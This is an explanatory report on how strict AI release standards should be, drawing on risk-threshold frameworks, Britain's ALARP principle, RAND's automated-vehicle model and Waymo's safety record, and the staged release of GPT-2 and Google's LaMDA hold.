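# Strict versus good-enough safety standards in decisions to release AI systems

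## What a release standard is, and what the dispute is about

A release standard, usually called "the bar" for short, is the condition that an AI system must meet before its developer or a regulator lets other people use it. Self-driving cars, chatbots and frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) all have one. Some standards are set by law or company policy, while others are only a manager's judgement at the time.

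A strict standard requires further work until the developer can show that serious harm is very unlikely. Critics call this perfectionism. A good-enough standard permits release once the remaining risk falls below some tolerable level, which the developer or regulator may state or imply. Strictness may prevent harm, but it delays release, which means losing revenue and whatever good the system would have done in the meantime, and it may let less careful rivals get ahead. A good-enough standard allows developers to release systems with known faults.

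### The decision to release

The company that built a frontier model usually decides whether to release it. It relies mainly on model evaluations (tests of what the model can do, including dangerous things), tests of the safeguards around the model, and judgements about who might misuse it and how. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a filter on requests, monitoring, or protection against theft of the model.

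*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the sequence that established risk-management standards prescribe. The developer first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then assesses the system's risk and compares it with those criteria. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and reassesses, repeating this until the risk is acceptable. If it can't make the risk acceptable, it halts the release, or recalls the model if customers already have it. The criteria apply to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place.

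Release need not be all or nothing, since a developer can also proceed by staged release, letting the system out in steps and using what it learns at each step to plan the next. Press reports tend to blur four quite different actions, often under the single word "pause":

- In a release hold, the developer has a finished model and does not release it.
- In a training pause, the developer stops the work of making a model. Models already in use stay in use.
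- Under limited access, selected users get the model before the public does, or instead of the public.
- In a withdrawal, the developer takes back a model it has already released.

These actions protect different people from different things. A hold keeps a model away from the public but not from the company's own staff, who may use it every day. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies govern internal use than about public releases. A withdrawal comes after exposure has begun and works only if the developer still controls the copies.

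### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can release a system that goes on to do serious harm, or hold back one that would have been safe. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat the first error as a false negative of risk assessment, because the assessment missed a real danger, and the second as a false positive. For any given quality of testing, a stricter standard leads to fewer harmful releases but more needless holds. Better testing can reduce both, but it takes time.

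Needless holds are harder to see. A harmful release leaves victims, incident reports and lawsuits. A needless hold leaves people who went without something they never had, and few of them will know it. The hold also removes the evidence that would expose the mistake, because only wide use could have shown that the system was safe. (For automated vehicles, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have tried to put a number on the lives lost by waiting.)

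Regulators and companies have different incentives in release decisions. Regulators are blamed for harmful releases but rarely for holding a system back needlessly, so we would expect them to lean towards caution. A company loses revenue as soon as it holds a system back, while much of the harm from a bad release may fall on people outside the company.

Harmful releases can also go unnoticed when the harm is severe but unlikely. If a developer releases a system with a 3% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 97% chance that no disaster happens and the decision looks sound in hindsight. A run of uneventful releases is therefore weak evidence that the standard is set correctly for rare catastrophes, though it is much better evidence for common, small harms.

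### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A developer can define its release standard by risk or by what the model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. In aviation, the American regulator sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

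A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a model must have certain safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled of the two and the harder to evaluate. Risk thresholds are more principled because they refer directly to the harm people care about. They also express different dangers in the same units, so a company can hold its cyber and biological risks to the same level. And a company that fixes the number in advance finds it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

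The risk of releasing a model is hard to measure. Testers can find out whether a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, but to estimate the risk, someone must also estimate how many people would try, how competent they are and how well society's defences would hold. Governments, rather than companies, have much of that information. There are few past incidents to count, so the estimates rest on modelling and expert opinion, which are least reliable for rare and very large harms. This uncertainty gives a company that wants to release a model plenty of room to arrive at a low estimate.

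Capability thresholds are easier to test against, but they can be too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and to give much less thought to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because other factors may prevent the harm, such as malicious actors having no access to the model. A company that sets its thresholds without estimating risk may also unintentionally tolerate far more danger in one area than in another.

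They recommend a compromise. A company should first define risk thresholds, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm to find the capability level at which risk would exceed those thresholds. It should base its decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. Risk estimates should inform those decisions but not settle them until the estimates improve.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2025 that capability thresholds were the most common type in developers' safety frameworks. More than a year later, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still relied on them but applied them unevenly. At some companies, reaching a threshold means "do not release" or "stop development". At others, each threshold triggers a particular set of safeguards. Many companies leave out a safety margin for errors in the assessment, though regulatory guidance calls for one. An announcement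 that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore mean different things at different companies.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Older industries have had longer to work out what "safe enough" means. In Britain, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This standard goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal held that mine owners must weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner could decline a precaution only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

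The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, later expressed this principle in numbers. It was responding to Sir Frank Layfield, who recommended in his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. Layfield also said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. In the resulting document, HSE said that this use of the word "tolerable" was new.

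HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, at the top, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. This region's lower boundary is about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society". In the broadly acceptable region, at the bottom, HSE would not usually require anything more. For the nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues put this region's upper boundary at 1 in 1,000,000 per year for a member of the public. In the tolerable region, between the two, people accept risks for the sake of the benefits, on condition that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable and are reviewed periodically.

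Actual risks are mostly well below the upper limits. In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. The upper limit alone is therefore seldom enough to settle a decision, and most arguments are about whether one more precaution is worth its cost when the risk is already in the tolerable region.

The test there deliberately favours safety. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. In between, the presumption is that the employer takes the precaution, even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis says there is no formula for how much more, but reports rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors. Under these, an employer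 can reasonably refuse a precaution only if it costs more than three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice its benefits for low risks to the public, or ten times its benefits for high risks to the public.

ALARP is a good-enough standard with a strict upper limit on risk. HSE says that it "does not represent zero risk" and that some harm will occur even where everyone has complied. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has likewise said that risk can never be precisely zero. Koessler and colleagues note that critics have called ALARP vague and blamed it for excessive caution and stifled innovation.

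It would also be harder to apply to AI than to a building site. In most cases HSE relies on established good practice instead of weighing the risk against the sacrifice. Where a technology is too new to have any, the employer must make that comparison from first principles. Frontier AI has little settled practice, so its developers would have to do this most of the time.

### A worked example

The comparison can be written as a rule. Let p₀ be the chance of serious harm if the developer releases now, and p₁ the chance after more safety work. H is the size of the harm, B the benefit lost for each month of delay and T the number of months. Waiting pays if

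(p₀ − p₁) × H > B × T

The left side is the expected harm that the extra work prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost to the delay. The figures below are invented. They could be in millions of pounds or any other unit, as long as harm and benefit use the same one. Each row assumes a two-month delay that loses 10 units of benefit a month.

| Size of harm (H) | Chance of harm, before and after | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Does waiting pay? |
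| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3% to 0.5% | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 0.4% | 1 | 20 | No |
| 100,000 | 0.5% to 0.4% | 100 | 20 | Yes |

With a harm of 1,000, two months of work must cut the chance of harm by at least two percentage points to break even. With a harm of 100,000, a cut of 0.02 percentage points is enough. Two people can therefore accept the same rule and the same test results and still disagree about release, because one is thinking of a costly fraud and the other of a pandemic.

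HSE's tilt towards safety would change some answers but not all. With H at 1,000, cutting the chance from 3% to 2% avoids 10 in expected harm at a cost of 20. The plain rule would not require that cut, but a factor of three would, because the cost is only twice the benefit. Cutting the chance from 0.5% to 0.4% costs twenty times what it gains, so even a factor of ten would not require it.

The rule is less exact than it looks, mainly because nobody knows the probabilities. HSE advises anyone doing such a calculation to vary the assumptions and see whether the answer changes. In the first row, a small change is enough. If the true starting chance were 2% instead of 3%, the work would avoid 15 and the wait would no longer be worthwhile. I doubt anyone could tell 2% from 3% for a frontier model, given what Koessler and colleagues say about the state of risk estimation.

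The rule also doesn't account for irreversible harm. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 lives as equal to the certain loss of 100, though a society can recover from losing 100 and perhaps not from losing 100,000. Some regulators correct for this. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million a year for one that kills 100, so the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 when deaths rise by a factor of 10. A developer can also end a delay whenever it likes, but it can't always recall a released system.

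The calculation also depends on competitors. Suppose one releases a similar system during the two months, and half the harm that the delay would have prevented happens anyway. The first row drops from 25 to 12.5, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. Society also loses less benefit from the delay, since users can turn to the competitor, but the company's own loss stays the same or grows. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company counts its competitors' expected systems as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

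### Three positions

Some people hold that developers should not build another system until they know with high confidence that it is safe. They think H could be as large as human extinction, and that even a tiny reduction in its probability therefore justifies a long wait. They would apply this standard before training as well as before release. One version of this view allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

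Others would allow a release if the risk is no higher than a stated tolerable level, as in aviation and nuclear power. The obvious objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Supporters reply that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, and that stating the level at least gives outsiders something to dispute.

A third group would release systems early and fix the faults that appear in use. They argue that no laboratory test reproduces what a large public will do with a system, so many faults will surface only after release, and it is better to find them while systems are weak and mistakes do little harm. The argument depends on developers being able to repair the mistakes.

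Hardly anyone in these camps asks for zero risk, but they disagree about how much risk to accept, who should decide, and how to check that a system meets the standard. Older industries offer limited guidance on the first question. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the accepted probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. On the second question, Koessler and colleagues favour regulators, who have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on outsiders. The third question arises because the developer usually runs the tests, estimates the risk and profits from the release. Proposed remedies include outside assessors, risk estimates by the regulator itself, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a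 system is safe enough for a given use.

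## Automated vehicles: the cost of waiting for near-perfect safety

Automated vehicles are the best-measured case in the dispute over release standards because they replace human drivers, whose crashes governments already count. Crashes kill close to 40,000 people a year on American roads, so holding back a vehicle that is safer than human drivers leads to more deaths. The harm from releasing a vehicle and the harm from waiting can therefore both be measured in deaths.

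In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how waiting for safer automated vehicles would affect road deaths. They compared a policy that allows vehicles onto the market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

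### How the model works

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths for each year with and without automated vehicles. Its results are not forecasts, because the user has to supply the assumptions: how much people would drive without automated vehicles, how much safer ordinary cars will get, when and how widely automated vehicles will spread, whether they will make people travel more, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners will be able to upgrade old ones.

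If we leave out changes in travel and in ordinary cars, the core of it is one multiplication:

lives saved in a year = D × s × r

The number of lives automated vehicles save each year is the number of road deaths there would be without them, multiplied by the share of miles they drive and the percentage by which they are safer than human drivers. If there would be 37,000 deaths without them, roughly the American toll in 2016, vehicles that drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer save 185 lives a year. Vehicles that drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer save about 26,600. The first vehicles therefore save few lives themselves, and nearly all the benefit comes later. The case for releasing them early is that much safer, widely used vehicles then arrive sooner.

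Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them in detail.

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Year vehicles become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years from release to 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

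Buyers adopt the nearly perfect vehicles faster because they have less to fear, but not fast enough to make up for starting 20 years late. By 2070, waiting has led to 520,000 more deaths.

The gap is smaller over shorter periods. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reported that early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Early release did better in the short term in nearly all scenarios.

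### The assumptions behind the result

In the RAND scenarios, vehicles improve largely because people use them. RAND reasoned that the software learns from varied roads and weather, and that the small test fleets of 2017, with safety drivers on board, were gathering miles too slowly. Much of the result depends on this improvement, because vehicles that drove 80% of all miles but stayed only 10% safer than humans would save about 3,000 lives a year, a ninth of what nearly perfect vehicles would save. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that waiting would lead to few extra deaths if vehicles could improve quickly without wide use, but they considered that implausible.

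The scenarios also assume that a vehicle rated 10% safer really is 10% safer. If it is, early release is almost certain to be the better choice, because each mile driven by a machine instead of a human becomes slightly less deadly. But a regulator has to decide whether to believe the rating. RAND said in 2017 that there was no accepted method for checking it, and a rough calculation shows why. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, with about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than that, a fleet would have to drive some 240 million miles without a single death. Showing a 10% advantage would take around 20 billion miles or more, because chance alone can change the number of deaths by nearly 10%.

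Showing that a vehicle is much safer than a human driver takes far fewer miles of driving than showing that it is slightly safer. A 10% standard is therefore harder to verify than a stricter one, and a developer who aims for 10% and slightly overestimates its vehicle's safety could release one that is worse than a human driver. This is a reason to require a margin well above 10%, even for someone who accepts the rest of the RAND argument.

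Kalra warned that a public backlash after one crash could stop the industry altogether, which might lead to more deaths than anything else. The model has no input for backlash, although a user could simulate it by slowing adoption. Partly for this reason, Kalra and Groves did not recommend release at 10%. They thought it might be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and that a "middle ground" could save the most lives. People who cite the study for the slogan in its title often omit these reservations.

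Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which was peer-reviewed.

### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, disputes the idea that fewer deaths overall is enough. His essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* challenges the same argument the RAND study makes, though it doesn't mention the study. He agrees that automated vehicles should be no worse on average than human drivers, and that a developer who has met that condition need not wait to exceed it, but he thinks there are other conditions to meet too.

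Koopman asks the reader to imagine that all cars become autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding vehicles that have just run red lights. Under the RAND model, this would count as 30,000 lives saved. He expects the public would find it unacceptable, and he thinks they would have good reason. In a less extreme version, robotaxi passengers face no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths would still fall by almost half, but people who can't afford a robotaxi would be in much more danger.

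He calls such concentrations of harm "risk hot spots". A low average can hide them, and they needn't involve injuries. Blocking a fire engine or driving past a stopped school bus is a safety failure even if nobody gets hurt that time.

Koopman also objects to comparing a fleet with an individual driver. Kalra asked whether society should let vehicles onto the road while they are "like teenage drivers". We accept teenage drivers, but they are a small share of traffic, they grow up, and more experienced drivers make allowances for them. A city in which every vehicle drove like an 18-year-old might well be more dangerous than it is now. The vehicles also share software, so a bad update can make all of them less safe at once, even if their record was good. A developer's past crash rate is therefore weaker evidence about its next version than it looks.

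He proposes that a vehicle meet a list of minimum conditions instead of a single number. Besides average safety, the conditions include competent defensive driving, obedience to the rules of the road, no known defect that would justify a recall, and no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group. He sees no reason to hold back a vehicle that meets them all until it is perfect, so his standard is still a good-enough one, though it has more conditions than RAND's.

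Failing any one condition can keep a vehicle that would save many lives off the road. Koopman accepts that his approach may save somewhat fewer lives at first, and says that developers can improve the total later. How many lives it is right to give up for a fairer distribution of risk is a moral question, and he mostly approaches it by predicting what the public will accept. Kalra's prediction is fairly similar. HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers, which is a precedent for treating the distribution of risk separately from the total number of lives saved.

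Koopman adds that cheap robotaxis could draw people away from buses and trains or make them travel more, so deaths could rise even as deaths per mile fell. This risk depends on how safe the vehicles are. If they are 10% safer than human drivers, an 11% increase in the miles their users travel cancels the gain, but if they are 80% safer, users would have to travel five times as many miles to cancel it.

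### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was one of two companies running large driverless taxi services in San Francisco in 2023. That August, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour.

On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. The vehicle's software had misread the collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and later resumed only supervised driving. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi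 business in December 2024.

This looks like the backlash that Kalra feared, but it ended only Cruise's service. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. A human driver caused the initial collision, but the Cruise vehicle then drove on with someone under it, which few attentive people would have done, so the public wasn't simply refusing to forgive a machine for an error that it would forgive in a person. The regulator objected to both the crash and how Cruise had reported it. Cruise had earlier published comparisons in which its vehicles crashed less often than human drivers, but these were little help once the regulator no longer trusted the company's information.

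### Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was slower. Google started the project in 2009, and the public could not take driverless rides until 2020, in Phoenix. Waymo still opens each city in stages, usually to its own employees first, then to people on an interest list, then to everyone. In Houston and Dallas, it admitted people from the list in February 2026 and everyone else in August, after more than 100,000 people had ridden in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas.

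Waymo decides for itself whether each new version is ready, using a safety case whose goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Koopman thinks this goal is necessary but too weak on its own, because a vehicle with a high crash rate can pass if nobody can identify a particular defect. Waymo uses its crash statistics to check the decision after release, not as the standard for making it.

Those statistics are very good. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The table gives Waymo's reported crashes per million miles.

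| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Earlier results were similar. A peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious or fatal crashes over the 220 million miles to the end of March.

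Waymo's own researchers did the analysis. They count Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The human benchmark uses police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. They don't adjust the other two outcomes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Other researchers have reviewed the method, and anyone can download the data.

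Waymo has an interest in finding its own cars safe, but other evidence agrees with its results. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over about 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than even people driving recent models with modern safety features. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. This method cannot give crash rates, but its results are consistent with the large drop in intersection crashes that Waymo found.

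The evidence still has limits. The benchmark is an average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. None of the cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that the vehicles travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The 95% figure reflects about three serious crashes, where the benchmark would predict 58. Even after 271 million miles, Waymo says it can't yet show a statistically significant difference in deaths, the outcome the RAND model is about.

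The record does bear on RAND's assumption about learning. In a 2024 study covering 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes. After nearly 40 times as many miles, the figure is 82%. The comparison is rough because Waymo has since moved into new cities and changed its benchmarks. Still, it suggests that a developer can get far beyond a 10% safety improvement without wide public use, at least for injuries and on a limited set of roads. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible, but they were imagining a car that any consumer could buy and drive anywhere. Waymo instead met a high standard in a few places and then added more, an option that RAND's comparison of early and late national release leaves out.

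### School buses

Waymo's figures also give some evidence that its robotaxis have not so far shifted risk onto people outside them, as Koopman worries robotaxis might. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% below. But the company does have a hot spot of the kind he describes.

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025, reports emerged that Waymo vehicles had stopped or slowed for such buses and then driven past. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street. Waymo updated the software, said every affected vehicle had the fix by mid-November, and in December announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles.

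The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly said no, and the vehicle drove past, according to the preliminary federal findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations it was examining had happened after the fix, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

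Crash rates don't capture any of this, because they leave out vehicles that pass a bus without hitting anyone. It's also unclear whether Waymo is worse than human drivers here. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning, but nobody has published a rate for either group. Still, the episode weakens the claim that developers can release a system and repair its faults as they appear. Although Waymo knew about this fault, could update every vehicle remotely and had a regulator watching, the regulator was still asking a year later whether the repair had worked.

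Even a single crash can be hard to judge. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports the company's claim that its vehicle braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the vehicle probably injured her less seriously than a human driver would have. Koopman would also ask whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a school at drop-off time.

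### What carries over to general-purpose models

Some of these lessons also apply to chatbots and frontier models. Delaying their release deprives users of benefits, although the loss is rarely as clear as a road death. Good average results can hide serious harm to a small group. A company that loses its regulator's trust may lose its permission to operate, even if its safety statistics are good. Staged release also works, but less well, because people can use a public chatbot from almost anywhere and for almost anything, whereas Waymo can confine a new version to one city.

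The safety measurements available for automated vehicles are much harder to reproduce for general-purpose AI models. Road crashes are frequent, and police and insurers have recorded them for decades. Researchers can also compare a robotaxi with the human driver it replaces, because both do the same job. Some uses of a general-purpose model allow a similar comparison. For example, researchers could compare its errors in answering medical questions with those of doctors. But there is no human accident rate to compare with the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Unlike pedestrians around a car, people who want to misuse a model also look for gaps in its safeguards.

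Crashes are local as well. The one that ended Cruise's service badly injured one person, and the regulator could stop the fleet within weeks. RAND's case for early release assumes that the harm done by early vehicles is limited and will be outweighed by the lives saved later. The same argument may hold for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, which are common and which a developer can usually correct, but not for an engineered pandemic, which would keep spreading after the developer had withdrawn the model. No one could build up a record like Waymo's for such an event either, since 271 million miles have not been enough to settle the question even for road deaths.

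## GPT-2, LaMDA and ChatGPT: early decisions to hold or release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. Researchers at the time normally published their models along with their results. GPT-2 can write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose by repeatedly predicting the next word.

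OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the harms the company feared from GPT-2: misleading news articles, online impersonation, and mass-produced abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, and released a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It withheld the model to allow time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish.

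OpenAI never said what standard the full GPT-2 model would have to meet before release. In May 2019 it listed factors it was weighing, including how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how soon others might publish something similar, any signs of misuse, and the demand for good uses. It set no threshold for any of them, so the decision remained a matter of judgement.

### Nine months of staged release

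OpenAI let GPT-2 out in four sizes, measured by the number of weights, or parameters.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's assessment at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Small enough for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the small version, but many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | No malicious use found; more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
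| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, according to Synced (2019). Before then, four research institutions studied the versions that were not yet public.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. In one group, 72% of readers found its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. A weakness of this reasoning is that if a developer compares each version only with the one before, every increase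 in credibility can look small even as the total increase grows.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist. The resulting models wrote consistent propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not whether anyone was attempting it.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. To see why, suppose that one article in 100 is machine-written and that the detector errs 5% of the time on both human and machine text. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 human-written ones, so more than four in five of the flagged articles would be human-written.

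### Were the feared harms absent, late or unmeasured?

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code to carry out such plans.

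This is decent evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about everyone else. Solaiman and colleagues say they could not rule out activity by states or sophisticated criminals, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking them. They also knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Once OpenAI had published the weights, anyone could run the model privately, and the company could not see how they used it.

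OpenAI could see much more of how people used its technology when it offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, as an online service from 2020. In 2022 it wrote that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, for purposes that ranged well beyond the political disinformation it had worried about and included spam for dubious medical products. In 2024 it reported that covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models, apparently without gaining much of an audience.

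The harms OpenAI had listed did occur, but later and with better models. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth misusing. Even on familiar topics it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, so a propagandist would have needed someone to sort through the output. How much harm GPT-2 itself did is unknown, though there is no sign that it was large.

It is also unclear whether the hold prevented much. Several groups had rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and others, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Researchers from Brown University did publish theirs. By November other developers had released even larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field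 an example of a complete staged release.

### The charge of publicity

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was withholding the model for publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those calling the decision an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, and The Next Web quoted a researcher who complained that reporters had seen the large model before any researcher he knew of. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, joked that every new human could also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. People who worked on AI policy viewed the decision much more favourably.

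The critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention, since it had said openly that it hoped to start a debate, but that doesn't make its concern insincere. Headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, but OpenAI's position was that it didn't know whether the model was dangerous and was more worried about text generators in general.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes a more practical objection from Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown researchers. He argued that the hold slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. OpenAI's results partly contradict him, since its best detector used a different kind of model, which outperformed a version of GPT-2 of similar size. From May, researchers could also train detectors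 without the weights, using a large set of sample texts from all four versions.

### What "staged release" means now

In 2019, staged release meant publishing the weights of a weaker model before those of a stronger one. Each release was permanent because anyone could download the weights. Most leading developers now keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, which allows the developers to monitor its use and withdraw it.

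The forum post *Staged release* argues that the term "staged release" has become vaguer. It can mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting only a few users (as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026), or opening the full model to everyone with some features turned off. These methods protect against different things. Admitting only a few users keeps most people away from a dangerous ability, while releasing a weaker version helps only if that version lacks the ability. The post considers all three methods largely unnecessary when a new model is only slightly better than those already available and the developer's tests and safeguards are good, but more important when the tests and safeguards are not good.

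### Google keeps LaMDA in-house

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in steps, engineers at Google were building a chatbot called Meena, later renamed LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* gives the fullest account of the project, mostly from current and former employees. The team asked to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles. Two of its main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The company ran experiments but would not offer a public demonstration. Both men left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.

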